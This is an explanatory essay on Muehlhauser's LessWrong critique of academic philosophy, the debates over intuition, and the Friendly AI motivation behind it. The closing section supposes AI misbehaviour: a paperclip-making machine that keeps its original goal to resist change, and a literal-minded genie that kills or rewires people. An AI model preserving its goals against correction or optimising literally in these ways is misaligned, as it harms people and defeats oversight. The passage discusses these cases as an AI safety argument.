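# Luke Muehlhauser's "Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline" and rationalist views of academic philosophy

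## What the 2011 post said and where it came from

On 28 March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, published *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* on LessWrong, a forum about better reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. The post was an attack on academic philosophy, the kind that university departments teach and journals publish. He argued that most philosophers use methods that have failed, and that people with a hard philosophical problem would do better to think like a cognitive scientist or an AI programmer.

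Regulars on LessWrong call themselves rationalists, meaning people who study the systematic errors of human judgment and try to correct their own. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a self-taught AI theorist who by 2011 had written hundreds of posts there, many on knowledge, free will, ethics and the mind. He had little patience with the professionals who worked on the same subjects.

Muehlhauser knew those professionals' work much better. He had been a fundamentalist Christian until he read contemporary atheist philosophers, and he wrote a philosophy blog and spent most of his spare time on the subject. He later ran the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found and which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His attack on philosophy is the second of eleven posts in *Rationality and Philosophy*, a series he wrote under the username lukeprog.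 The first post, published eight days earlier, defended philosophy.

### Quinean naturalism and the dispute of March 2011

In that first post, *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, Muehlhauser told LessWrong's readers that the philosophy supposedly developed in their community had been a standard position in universities for half a century. "Mainstream philosophy" is his name for academic philosophy. The position is Quinean naturalism, named after the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine, who worked it out in the 1960s. It holds that philosophy is continuous with science and has no separate source of knowledge.

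The clearest case is the theory of knowledge. Philosophers had traditionally looked for a foundation, certain in itself, that could support science from outside. Quine thought there was none, and that it made more sense to study how people get from sensory stimulation to a picture of the world, which is a question for psychology. This looks circular, since it uses science to justify science. Muehlhauser's answer, which he attributes to both Quine and Yudkowsky, is that people can only reason with the minds they already have, but they can still use their present methods to find faults in those same methods.

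Muehlhauser listed about a dozen other similarities between Quine and LessWrong. Quine denied that people know anything independently of experience, had no interest in endless arguments over the meaning of vague words like "knowledge", and often preferred to dissolve a question by explaining why it seems puzzling, so that nothing is left to answer. Yudkowsky had once complained that he had never heard of a central collection of this kind of philosophy. Muehlhauser replied that hundreds of philosophers work this way, though he admitted that they are a minority and that most of their colleagues pay little attention to cognitive science. One commenter thought LessWrong was closer to logical empiricism than to Quine. Logical empiricism was the earlier movement of Rudolf Carnap and others that tried to rebuild knowledge from logic and observation. Muehlhauser granted some of this but said that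 logical empiricism, unlike Quine's movement, was basically dead.

Yudkowsky rejected the pedigree. In the comments under the post, he wrote that he had invented the relevant positions himself when his work on AI needed them, and had searched for the closest existing position in philosophy only afterwards. He mainly meant his views on the nature of morality. He said that the philosophers' versions were never quite right for his purposes, and that some ideas take less work to reinvent than to look up and modify.

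Muehlhauser accepted Yudkowsky's word that he had reached his position independently. They disagreed mainly about what counts as doing philosophy well, and argued about it using the example of free will. Muehlhauser counted it as common ground that Quine and Yudkowsky both rejected libertarian free will, the power to make a choice that prior causes do not fix. Yudkowsky answered that he had rejected it at about fourteen, when he first considered the problem, and that a school of philosophers who agreed with him on this had so far done grade-school arithmetic and no calculus.

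Yudkowsky wanted a description of the cognitive algorithm, the mental computation that makes people feel free and leads them to argue about free will. Roughly, a brain making a choice has to list several actions, label each one as reachable, and compare their results before it settles on one. During the comparison, every labelled action seems open. The person reports that the future really was open, and philosophers then wonder how this can fit with physics. Describing the labelling step explains the feeling, so nobody needs to find room in physics for an uncaused choice. Yudkowsky was right to distinguish this from merely denying free will, which leaves the feeling unexplained.

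Yudkowsky asked Muehlhauser to name one question that Quineans had taken apart in this way, and to sketch the algorithm. Muehlhauser had already pointed to Eric Schwitzgebel's work on how introspection leads philosophers into confusion, and he promised a fuller post. He also objected to the test, because much of Yudkowsky's own writing does something else, such as advising people how to reason when they know they are biased, and some naturalists had written whole books of that sort. It is hard to see why such work would be worth reading on LessWrong but worthless in a philosopher's book.

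Muehlhauser then listed more than twenty useful contributions from academic philosophy. Yudkowsky went through about half of them and credited several of the best to other fields. He assigned Alfred Tarski's theory of truth to mathematics, Judea Pearl's theory of causation to mathematics and AI research, and Nick Bostrom's work to the transhumanist movement, whose members hope to improve human beings through technology. He did accept that philosophers had done good work on a few puzzles about probability and choice. But a critic who reassigns each success to a neighbouring field will always find that philosophy has too few. Tarski's theory is an especially bad choice for reassignment, because philosophers count it among their own field's triumphs.

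The dispute was smaller than its thread of more than 300 comments suggests. Muehlhauser never told anyone to read Quine, and he added a note to the post saying that statistics, AI and cognitive science would be far more useful to most people. Yudkowsky accepted that philosophers can be useful and that their vocabulary is sometimes worth using. He denied only that LessWrong was an offshoot of their tradition, and Muehlhauser declared the disagreement resolved. They still differed about whether rationalists should search the naturalists' books for good ideas. Yudkowsky expected such reading to teach bad habits of thought. Muehlhauser, who had left Christianity because of arguments in those same books, found the warning paternalistic.

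### Three verdicts and seven explanations

Muehlhauser opened *Diseased Discipline* by saying that he probably agreed more with Yudkowsky than with many of LessWrong's readers about the value of academic philosophy, a disagreement that already existed on the site. The post goes through academic philosophy in three parts, from worst to best.

Muehlhauser criticizes continental and postmodern philosophers most harshly. He says much of their work does not even try to be clear, rigorous or scientifically respectable, and compares it to an uncle's musings on the meaning of life, with long footnotes added. He names no author and examines no argument, so he gives readers who don't already share this opinion no reason to adopt it.

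Muehlhauser grants that analytic philosophy, the dominant English-language tradition, which values explicit argument and clear definition, is clearer and better with mathematics than other philosophy. But he thinks analytic philosophers are only slightly better at avoiding three mistakes: using categories that seem simple but hide all the difficulty, creating puzzles through loose language, and proposing hypotheses about things outside nature. Worse, in his view, they rely mainly on intuition, meaning judgments that seem true without conscious reasoning, while knowing almost nothing about the brain processes that produce it.

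That leaves the Quinean naturalists, whose basic beliefs Muehlhauser shares. They know that intuitions come from cognitive algorithms and that people are full of biases, and some of them are Bayesians, who hold beliefs in degrees and revise them by the rules of probability. Even so, he finds much less value per page in their work than in behavioural economics, neuroscience, AI or statistics. This is puzzling because ignorance of the basics cannot explain it. He offers seven hypotheses of quite different kinds, which he bases on "thousands of hours in the literature".

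Some of them concern incentives. Muehlhauser says many philosophers have picked up the idea, often from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, that philosophy ought to be useless and that anything useful must be science or mathematics. His evidence is an anecdote from the philosopher Michael Bishop, whose colleagues often complained that his 2004 book was too useful. He says journals also favour established debates. An author has a better chance of publishing a paper on Gettier problems (cases where someone has a true and well-supported belief that still does not seem to be knowledge) than one on how a superintelligent machine could keep its goals while changing its own code millions of times. He also says naturalists spend their time finding new ways to argue that people are made of atoms, because most of their colleagues reject the basics.

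Two more hypotheses are about training. The first is that many naturalists have never studied cognitive science or AI. Muehlhauser thinks they need cognitive science because the brain is the tool they work with, and AI because nobody can write a confused concept in a programming language. That last claim is too strong. Code can run perfectly and still rest on a muddled idea of, say, what a goal is, though the programmer does have to make every step explicit. The second hypothesis is that philosophers who have learned the traditional positions will start from them and adjust, when it would often be better to scrap them and begin again from physics, linguistics and cognitive science.

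Muehlhauser's model for starting over is Yudkowsky, who worked alone and looked up the standard positions afterwards. The example is awkward because Muehlhauser had just spent a week arguing that Quineans had held Yudkowsky's starting points since the 1960s. If so, an able person can reach these positions without the help of philosophers, though philosophers reached them first. Muehlhauser himself gives a counterexample, noting that Pearl built his work on causation on earlier philosophical accounts.

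Muehlhauser's complaint about method is that philosophers look backwards. Scientists also mention their predecessors, but he says even naturalistic philosophers keep reinterpreting David Hume and John Dewey when they could be working on the problem.

The seventh item, that much of the naturalists' useful work is not at the cutting edge, restates what the other six are meant to explain. Muehlhauser's examples show the standard he applies. He calls David Chalmers's paper on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines could design ever more intelligent machines, the best summary available, but faults it for going less far than a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. He uses "cutting edge" largely to mean work on the problems that people on LessWrong cared about, so excellent work in the philosophy of law or art might not count.

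Muehlhauser makes exceptions for Bostrom, who was then studying catastrophic risks at Oxford, and Daniel Dennett, who wrote on the mind. He considers their work both good and cutting-edge. He also sees a role for philosophers who keep arguing for atheism, having been one of their converts. But he says 95% of philosophy is of no use to him, and gives no count to support the figure. Somebody could check his hypotheses about journals and training by looking at what editors accept or what graduate students study. Muehlhauser did not do this, and he called them hypotheses, so they are best read as the impressions of a well-read amateur.

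### The remedy and its eleven rules

Muehlhauser says that many important problems are philosophical and that nobody can avoid them. He advises people to study mathematics and science first, ask a rationalist who knows the literature what the standard positions are, and read only the particular works that look really useful. He leaves the murky remainder to people who have already spent years on it, including himself.

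He then gives eleven rules for writing philosophy, and anyone who expects a revolution will be surprised by them. Eight would fit in any student handbook:

- keep each article under twenty pages, with one or two main ideas;
- open with the context and goals;
- use the field's standard terms, or explain what is wrong with them;
- write simply, with plenty of headings and signposts;
- cite the relevant literature;
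- end with a summary and directions for further research;
- ask other rationalists to read drafts, then rewrite;
- format the article attractively and publish it.

Academic philosophers already do most of this, but writers on LessWrong did not. Muehlhauser acknowledges this when he wishes that Yudkowsky's best work were not scattered across hundreds of blog posts in a private vocabulary. The ninth rule is to use one's rationality training but avoid LessWrong's jargon, because standard terms nearly always exist.

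Only two of the rules would require academic philosophers to change how they work. One is not to dwell on "old dead guys" or on arguments about words. The other, which Muehlhauser marks as central, is to think like a cognitive scientist and AI programmer, which means watching for biases, treating one's intuitions as the output of an algorithm, and changing one's beliefs when the evidence changes. He takes this method from LessWrong, though his rules about conduct come from the universities. His case depends entirely on the rule about method, but the post contains no worked example of somebody following it to an answer that philosophers had missed.

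### The 2012 curriculum

Muehlhauser, by then running a research institute, proposed a course of study based on this diagnosis in *Train Philosophers with Pearl and Kahneman, not Plato and Kant* (December 2012). It starts with the introductory courses at five leading American departments (New York University, Rutgers, Princeton, Michigan and Harvard). He says students there spend much of their time on authors who knew nothing of modern logic, probability theory or science, and on twentieth-century philosophers who ignored psychology. Following Bertrand Russell, he suspects that this attracts inexact thinkers and puts off exact ones. He also thinks it teaches students to respect methods that have failed.

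Pearl stands in the title for formal methods, in particular for diagrams that represent how probabilities depend on one another. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman stands for the science of human reasoning. Muehlhauser proposes twelve exchanges, among them these:

| More of | Less of |
|---|---|
| Bayesian rationality, the study of biases and how to counter them | informal "critical thinking skills" |
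| psychology of concepts, machine learning | conceptual analysis (defining a concept by necessary and sufficient conditions) |
| physics and cosmology | metaphysics from before 1980 |
| psychology of choice | philosophy of free will |
| cognitive psychology and neuroscience | philosophy of mind from before 1980 |
| moral psychology, decision theory, game theory | moral philosophy that relies on intuition |

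Six of the twelve exchanges cut back work from before 1980, which includes Quine's own work of the 1960s. The reading list has eight books, including textbooks of mathematical logic, AI, the theory of computation and modern physics, and Muehlhauser warns that these have many prerequisites. After this training, he would let students tackle the big questions and even read twentieth-century analytic philosophy, since they should by then be protected against its habits. He bets that they would get farther than students trained on Plato and Kant. He cites no results from such students, although he says a department at Carnegie Mellon University already taught somewhat in this way.

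The exchange in the last row of the table drew the best objection. A commenter with a degree in cognitive science pointed out that moral psychology describes how people make moral judgments but cannot show which judgments are correct. Adding decision theory does not solve this problem, because it sidesteps the debate over whether people should judge actions by their consequences at all. The commenter also noticed that the course had no political theory, and asked how it would address what justice is. Another reader defended Muehlhauser, saying that students would learn moral psychology to understand where their intuitions come from, and that nobody was proposing to adopt those intuitions as a moral theory.

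That defence is fair but incomplete, and Muehlhauser did write "more" and "less" rather than "only" and "none". Knowing where an intuition comes from helps a student decide how far to trust it, but the student still has to decide what to do. Decision theory covers how to pursue goals under uncertainty, but not which goals are worth having. None of the eight books is about that second question, which is a strange omission from a curriculum whose designer cared about the values of future machines.

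Other commenters doubted that a blogger in his twenties could reform a university subject, and one asked whether he had a plan to do so without antagonising the people who teach it. Muehlhauser replied that he did not expect to change university teaching quickly enough to make a difference. He was writing for "amateur philosophers, autodidacts", and students of computing and mathematics who might work on Friendly AI, the forum's term for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. When asked how he would reach them, he mentioned hundreds of hours of conversation with promising people and a list of university courses a colleague was compiling. The proposal is easier to defend on these terms, because it only has to be a better use of a few years than a philosophy degree for someone who wants to work on Friendly AI and believes that time is short.

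## The argument that philosophers rely too much on intuition

Muehlhauser wanted to replace so much old philosophy with psychology because he distrusted the intuitions on which philosophers rely. In *Philosophy* he gave this complaint only a few lines, and repeated a remark by Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, that philosophers are "spectacularly bad" at understanding that cognitive algorithms generate their intuitions. Muehlhauser worked the argument out in later posts of the series. It has four steps:

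1. Philosophers use intuitions as scientists use observations, to support some theories and refute others.
2. An intuition is the output of a cognitive algorithm that its owner cannot inspect.
3. Some of these algorithms give wrong answers, or give different people different answers.
4. So an intuition is good evidence only where there is some reason to trust the process behind it.

Examples of the first step are easy to find. In her defence of abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson asks readers to imagine waking up with a sick violinist connected to their kidneys, and relies on their feeling that they may disconnect him. In the second step, Muehlhauser excludes memory and perception, and requires that the process behind an intuition be hidden from the person who has it. If people could see the process, they could cite whatever it relied on, and the intuition would add nothing. He traces intuitions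 to evolution, unconscious learning, and people's habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one.

Muehlhauser thinks intuitions have some value. In one experiment he cites, basketball experts predicted tournament results better when they answered at once than when they deliberated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar examples, such as the expert who senses that an infant has sepsis. These experts soon find out whether they were right and can learn from it, but no one gets such feedback on whether it is permissible to disconnect the violinist in Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment.

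Muehlhauser adopts the philosopher Robert Cummins's version of this argument, which is a dilemma. Checking an intuition requires another way to find the answer, and anyone who has another way does not need the intuition. But an intuition that has been checked in some cases can still be useful in others. A doctor can compare her hunches with laboratory results for a year and then rely on them where there is no laboratory. This is harder to do in philosophy because there are so few agreed answers to practise on.

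Defenders of intuition reply that eyesight is in the same position, since nobody can check the senses without using them. But touch can correct sight, and a person who misjudges a step falls over. Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher Brian Talbot, who says such replies give people reasons to want to trust intuitions but no evidence that they are reliable. The demand for reliability suits some intuitions better than others. The forum post *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* applies it to intuitions used to predict something, such as a gut feeling that a stranger is untrustworthy. It is less clear what the feeling about the violinist would predict.

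### The definition of knowledge

Muehlhauser's favourite example of philosophers using intuition is the attempt to define knowledge. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the aim as finding conditions that are each necessary for knowing something and together sufficient. An obvious candidate is true belief held on good grounds. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published the first Gettier problems, which are proposed counterexamples to this definition.

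In a case of the same type, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Unknown to Bob, a thief has taken the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but most philosophers say that he doesn't know it, because he is right by luck.

A philosopher might repair the definition by adding that the belief must not depend on a falsehood. This excludes Bob's belief, which depends on the false assumption that Jill still has the Buick. Someone else then describes a driver who looks at a real barn in a district where, unknown to him, nearly all the other apparent barns are painted fronts. His belief doesn't depend on a falsehood, yet many philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn, so the definition needs another repair. Each time, intuitions about a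 case decide whether the definition fails. Brian Weatherson called this cycle "the analysis of knowledge merry-go-round".

In *Concepts Don't Work That Way* (2011), Muehlhauser argued that it is hopeless to search for exact definitions of concepts such as knowledge by consulting intuitions, because the brain does not store concepts as necessary and sufficient conditions. Psychologists had found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, and that they disagree about borderline cases. One would expect this if the mind compares things with typical examples, but not if it consults a definition.

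The psychology is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in 1983 that people also rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though "odd number" has an exact definition. A LessWrong commenter made the general point that a concept can be fuzzy in people's minds and still refer to something definite in the world. People recognised water by its look and taste for thousands of years before learning that it is H2O. Experiments on how people sort birds can't settle whether knowledge is like water in this respect. A better reason for pessimism is that philosophers have spent sixty years trying to define knowledge without agreeing on a definition.

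### Whether other people share the intuitions

A philosopher who says that Bob doesn't know is not reporting a personal quirk. He expects other people to agree. In *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way* (2012), Muehlhauser collected experiments that seemed to show they don't:

| Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| A burglar swaps Peter's watch for a plastic one while he showers. Does Peter know there is a watch on the table? | men 41%, women 71% |
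| The same, with a slightly different story about a woman | men 36%, women 75% |
| If physics fixes everything that happens, can a person be free to choose whether to murder someone? | men 35%, women 63% |
| Does Bob know that Jill drives an American car? | Westerners 26%, East Asians 56%, South Asians 61% |

Later studies failed to reproduce most of these large differences. The figures about Bob come from a 2001 paper by Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, whose two Asian groups had just 23 people each. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the experiment in 2015 and found no cultural difference, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost also reported failing to reproduce the result that year. In 2017 Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues tested Gettier cases in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. People in all four countries tended to deny that the character had knowledge, which contradicted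 Stich's own best-known result. Toni Adleberg, Morgan Thompson and Eddy Nahmias tested 14 scenarios and failed to reproduce the differences between men and women.

The evidence about names is stronger. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Saul Kripke asked readers to suppose that a man named Schmidt did the work and Gödel got the credit. Descriptivism implies that when these people say "Gödel", they would mean Schmidt, because he fits their description. The causal-historical view implies that they would mean Gödel, because the chain of speakers from whom they got the name goes back to him. Kripke thought they would obviously mean Gödel, and many philosophers gave up descriptivism partly because of this case.

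Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich gave such stories to students in the United States and Hong Kong in 2004. Somewhat more than half of the American answers agreed with Kripke, compared with about a third of those from Hong Kong. James Beebe and Ryan Undercoffer still found a cultural difference in 2016, after changing the stories to address the critics' objections. The disagreement among the Americans may be a bigger problem for Kripke than the difference between the countries, since so many people from his own culture did not find his answer obvious.

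Commenters on LessWrong also argued that people who answer differently may not disagree, because they may take a word like "knows" or "refers" in different senses. One commenter quoted the Harvard philosopher Richard Moran, who joked that experimenters should explain the background to their subjects, let them ask questions, assign some reading, and perhaps grade their essays, as in a philosophy class. The joke has a serious point, because philosophers do not claim to rely on snap answers from people who have just met a puzzle. But this argument also gives philosophers an easy way to dismiss any survey they dislike.

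Experimental philosophy, which uses psychological experiments to study the judgments philosophers rely on, has a respectable record overall. Florian Cova and colleagues repeated 40 of its studies and reported in 2018 that about 70% of the results held up. How far those results count against Muehlhauser's third step is a separate question. Joshua Knobe, a founder of the field, argued in 2019 that intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups, citing 30 studies in which a pattern found in one population turned up in another. Stich and Machery replied that he had badly misdescribed the research. Both sides may be partly right, since a pattern can appear everywhere and still be stronger in some places than in others. But the Buick case can no longer serve as proof that intuitions about knowledge depend on culture.

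### Experiments on philosophers

Evidence about philosophers themselves bears more directly on the argument. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), whom Muehlhauser cites, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by causing another person's death. The order should not matter, but it affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also changed which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

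In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the defence that experts would do better if they stopped to think. They made some participants wait and consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not help. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue were as easily swayed as the rest. This is the best evidence in Muehlhauser's favour, because it doesn't depend on comparing cultures and it concerns trained people judging familiar cases. But the study covered only a few kinds of moral story, so it doesn't show whether philosophers' views of Bob and his friend's car are equally unsteady.

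His other evidence about philosophers, their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, is much weaker. The test has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues gave the test to people online in 2010, and those with graduate training in philosophy averaged 1.32 out of 3. Muehlhauser compared this with 1.53 for people waiting by a river for a firework display, 2.18 for MIT students and 2.69 for people at a LessWrong meetup.

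But the samples are not comparable. People who choose to attend a LessWrong meetup like this sort of puzzle, and many would have seen these particular ones, because the site often discusses the psychology of bias. Livengood and colleagues made the proper comparison, which is with other people who took the same survey. Among more than 4,000 participants, those with philosophical training were significantly more reflective than others with the same level of education. So Muehlhauser used a number from the paper to suggest that philosophers are unexceptional, even though its main finding was that they are unusually good at questioning what seems obvious.

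### Disagreement among experts

Muehlhauser also argues from results. If intuition worked, philosophers should have come to agree by now. He cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked their colleagues which positions they accept or lean towards. They ran it again in 2020, when 1,785 philosophers replied:

| Positions | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
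| Right action depends on duty / consequences / virtue | 25% / 24% / 18% | 32% / 31% / 37% |
| Knowledge comes mainly from experience / reason | 35% / 27% | 44% / 34% |
| The mind is physical / not physical | 57% / 27% | 52% / 32% |

The 2020 figures include people who accepted more than one position, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but neither shows anything like a consensus. If the three theories of right action exclude one another, most of the experts who hold one of them are wrong, even though they usually know the arguments on the other side.

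Some philosophers accept this. In *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge*, János Tőzsér (2023) lists what his profession agrees on: trifles, conditional statements, useful distinctions, the known strengths and weaknesses of theories, and a few refutations. He finds almost no positive answers to the big questions, and he has little hope that experimental philosophy or any other new method will supply them. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument from disagreement and still reject Muehlhauser's remedy.

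To justify his remedy for philosophers' disagreement, Muehlhauser has to show that intuition causes it. His best argument compares philosophy with mathematics. He says that mathematicians and philosophers nearly always agree about whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. But mathematicians start from axioms and proved theorems, while philosophers start from claims about the world for which they often have little evidence beyond intuition. He identifies the problem well, but if there is no better evidence on a question, giving up intuition will leave people with less evidence and no more agreement.

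Philosophers are evenly divided on whether a person can judge that an act is wrong without feeling any motive to avoid it. Muehlhauser uses this as an example of a question that psychologists have settled, because some patients with damage to the brain's reward system make moral judgments without feeling motivated to act on them. But he admits in a note that many philosophers may hold a weaker view, which these patients do not refute. The brain research therefore rules out one position but does not settle the debate about the others.

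A selection effect also explains some of the disagreement. A commenter under the 2011 post observed that people call a question philosophical only while nobody knows how to answer it, which is why philosophers no longer study the motion of the planets. John Horgan's *Philosophers Push Back* collects replies from philosophers who count the invention of science among their field's achievements. If answered questions leave the field, the remaining ones will always look hopeless, whatever method philosophers use. Knowing this does little to help someone decide which theory of right action to believe today.

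### Richard Chappell and the zombies

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected to the premise that his colleagues misunderstand their own minds. "We can agree on all the facts about how human psychology works," he wrote in the comments under the 2011 post. The disagreement is about what those facts imply for knowledge. Many philosophers hold that explaining where a judgment came from does not by itself discredit it, and call the opposite view the genetic fallacy. Chappell added that some questions are not empirical, such as how confident a person should be given certain evidence.

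This is a good reply to the second step of the argument as Muehlhauser first put it, because a cognitive algorithm also produces the belief that two and two make four. Amia Srinivasan, in *The Archimedean Urge* (2015), lists arguments that use the origins of beliefs against morality, mathematics, logic, belief in God and the denial of anything supernatural. For an argument of this type to be good, a critic has to show that the process would have produced the same belief whether or not that belief was true.

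Yudkowsky answered with the example of philosophical zombies. A zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that talks about its pain but has no experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have used zombies to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. They argue that if zombies are conceivable, then they are possible, and if they are possible, there is more to experience than physics. Yudkowsky recalled Chappell treating the apparent conceivability of zombies as a fact he could access directly. Yudkowsky thought Chappell should have asked what sort of thinking made them seem conceivable.

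Yudkowsky and Chappell had argued about this before. In *Zombie Responses* (2008), Yudkowsky insisted on separate words for not having noticed a contradiction and for there being none. Getting from the first to the second can take an enormous amount of work, even in logic problems that look simple. In 2011, Chappell similarly separated the question of whether zombies are coherent from the question of what makes them seem so, and said that cognitive science answers only the second.

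Other commenters then asked Chappell what reason he had to think zombies coherent, besides their seeming so to him. They thought his argument went from "people think zombies are conceivable" to "zombies are conceivable" to "physicalism is false", and that psychology had undermined the starting point. Chappell said his argument began with the second claim, which he thought a person could know without inferring it from anything. If every belief needed independent support, he said, nobody could know anything.

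Chappell's critics compared zombies to a cold object whose molecules move as fast as a hot object's. Someone confused about heat might think he could imagine such an object. Chappell replied that heat in the physical sense is whatever makes mercury expand and ice melt, so once molecular motion does all this, there is nothing left to explain. He thought experience is not defined by what it does, and he challenged physicalists to define it that way or to show how the physical facts imply it without such a definition. One commenter tried to define the pain of a stubbed toe by listing its location, the urge to make it stop and the associations it brings, and found hardly anything left over. Chappell would presumably have objected that the list omits how the pain feels.

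The most promising objection came from a commenter who noted that people can imagine a ball without imagining its colour, but perhaps cannot imagine a ball that has no colour. Someone who thinks he is imagining a zombie may likewise be imagining an ordinary person without imagining that person's experiences. Yudkowsky had asked for this kind of explanation, which describes a mental process that would make zombies seem conceivable even if they were not. The commenter only sketched it, and nobody in the thread tested it or showed that Chappell was making this mistake.

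The discussion stalled over what counts as evidence. Chappell held that if zombies are coherent, their coherence is part of his evidence, and if they are not, he never had that evidence. Two people may therefore be unable to agree on the evidence until they agree on whether zombies are coherent. When one commenter pressed him for reasons, he said the belief fitted his other beliefs and that he saw no good reason to think it false. Later he noticed his comments were getting few votes and declined to go into more detail.

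Chappell showed that his opponents needed a theory of evidence as well as a theory of the brain, and that they had been treating a disputed philosophical position as a finding of psychology. But as his critics showed, his own position offers little to a person who might be mistaken. A false intuition of coherence feels just like a true one, so he should be less certain than if he had a proof. Neither side settled whether zombies are coherent. In the 2020 survey, 16% of philosophers called zombies inconceivable, 37% conceivable but impossible, and 24% possible, which suggests that philosophers are less credulous about them than Yudkowsky implied.

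The same dispute came up again in 2012 under Muehlhauser's post on shared intuitions. A philosopher whom the others called Richard said that his colleagues offer a claim itself as evidence, not the fact that they have an intuition about it, and that a thought experiment helps people see that the claim is true. Muehlhauser compared this to a believer who learns about Jesus from the Holy Spirit and, when told that such messages are unreliable, replies that he is arguing from the content of the message, not from having received it. Richard answered that everyone has to start from intuitions, just as a Bayesian has to start from prior probabilities. That is true, but a Bayesian who learns that a source is unreliable has to become less confident in what he learned from it. A later commenter made the more modest complaint that some arguments rest only on intuition and are stated with more certainty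 than its record in that area can support. This complaint doesn't depend on cultural differences or a general theory of concepts, and it allows philosophers to keep using intuitions as long as they are less sure of them.

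## Why Friendly AI was said to need correct philosophy in time

Muehlhauser thought some philosophical questions needed answers urgently, because people would soon build machines whose behaviour depended on those answers. This was the practical reason for his impatience with academic philosophy, though it is easy to miss in *Philosophy*. The body of the post mentions only one such question, in passing, which is how a superintelligent machine could keep its utility function while changing its own code. A utility function gives each possible outcome a score, and a machine built around one tries to bring about outcomes with high scores.

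Muehlhauser was more outspoken elsewhere on LessWrong. In a discussion of the nature of morality, he said he wanted answers by the time machines overtook people, and hoped to find them in 15 years rather than 20. Yudkowsky replied that he had already resolved the main confusion, and that 15 years was a long time to spend absorbing someone else's solution. Muehlhauser made a fuller case in a 2012 book chapter and a 2013 blog post. The blog post ends by calling philosophical work on Friendly AI "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase he credits to Bostrom.

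### The Golem Genie

In their 2012 book chapter *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone describes to it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that follows orders to the letter.

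The genie stands for an AI that improves its own design until nobody can stop it. Muehlhauser and Helm do not expect such a machine to grow out of a bad goal, because skill at reaching goals brings neither modesty nor any openness to moral argument. A machine that aims to make paperclips can predict that a version of itself with other aims would make fewer, so it has a reason to keep the aim it started with. They try several moral theories on a machine that is extremely powerful and takes its instructions literally:

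| Instruction | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one blissful experience |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground |
| Obey a list of rules | Break a rule when two of them conflict, or meet a case that none of them covers |

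Muehlhauser and Helm call the search for a better moral theory a "moral theory merry-go-round", borrowing Weatherson's phrase about knowledge. People have been searching for thousands of years, so another fifty years may not be enough.

The argument relies on intuition more than one would expect from Muehlhauser. Readers reject a universe of tiny blissful minds because it seems horrible, and Thomson's violinist thought experiment relies on the same kind of evidence. The chapter also discusses psychology and neuroscience, but that research shows only that human desires are complicated and often inconsistent. A convinced hedonist could accept all of it and still want the genie to create that universe. Muehlhauser and Helm favour theories based on ideal preferences, which are roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. They call this approach promising but do not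 claim to have a finished theory.

Muehlhauser's advice to think like an AI programmer makes more sense in this setting. A programmer has to find every gap in an explanation, including those a listener would fill without noticing. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the machine ethics specialists Anderson and Anderson, who wrote that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine".

They use pleasure as an example. According to research they cite, pleasure is a gloss that certain brain regions add to a sensation, not a sensation itself. A machine told to maximise this gloss could apply it to whichever experience is easiest to provide, such as lying still. If the programmer instead defines pleasure as any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest number it can hold. Neither result is what people meant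 by pleasure, so the word must carry conditions that nobody had stated. Trying to program the concept reveals those conditions, though it doesn't show how to write a better definition.

This method works only on machines without common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm say in a note that they mean a future AI with an explicit utility function, not the systems of their day that learned to maximise a reward. Today's language models interpret vague requests much as a person would, so someone can give one a thoroughly confused concept, get fluent, useful work back, and never discover the confusion.

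### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, which Muehlhauser posted in November 2013, describes how he hoped to turn vague wishes about Friendly AI into a working machine. His model was causation, which philosophers discussed for centuries before Pearl and others expressed it in mathematics and engineers turned the mathematics into software. Friendly AI would be developed the same way, one part at a time, starting from the wishes that the AI should be benevolent, leave room for moral progress, and stay benevolent while it rewrites itself.

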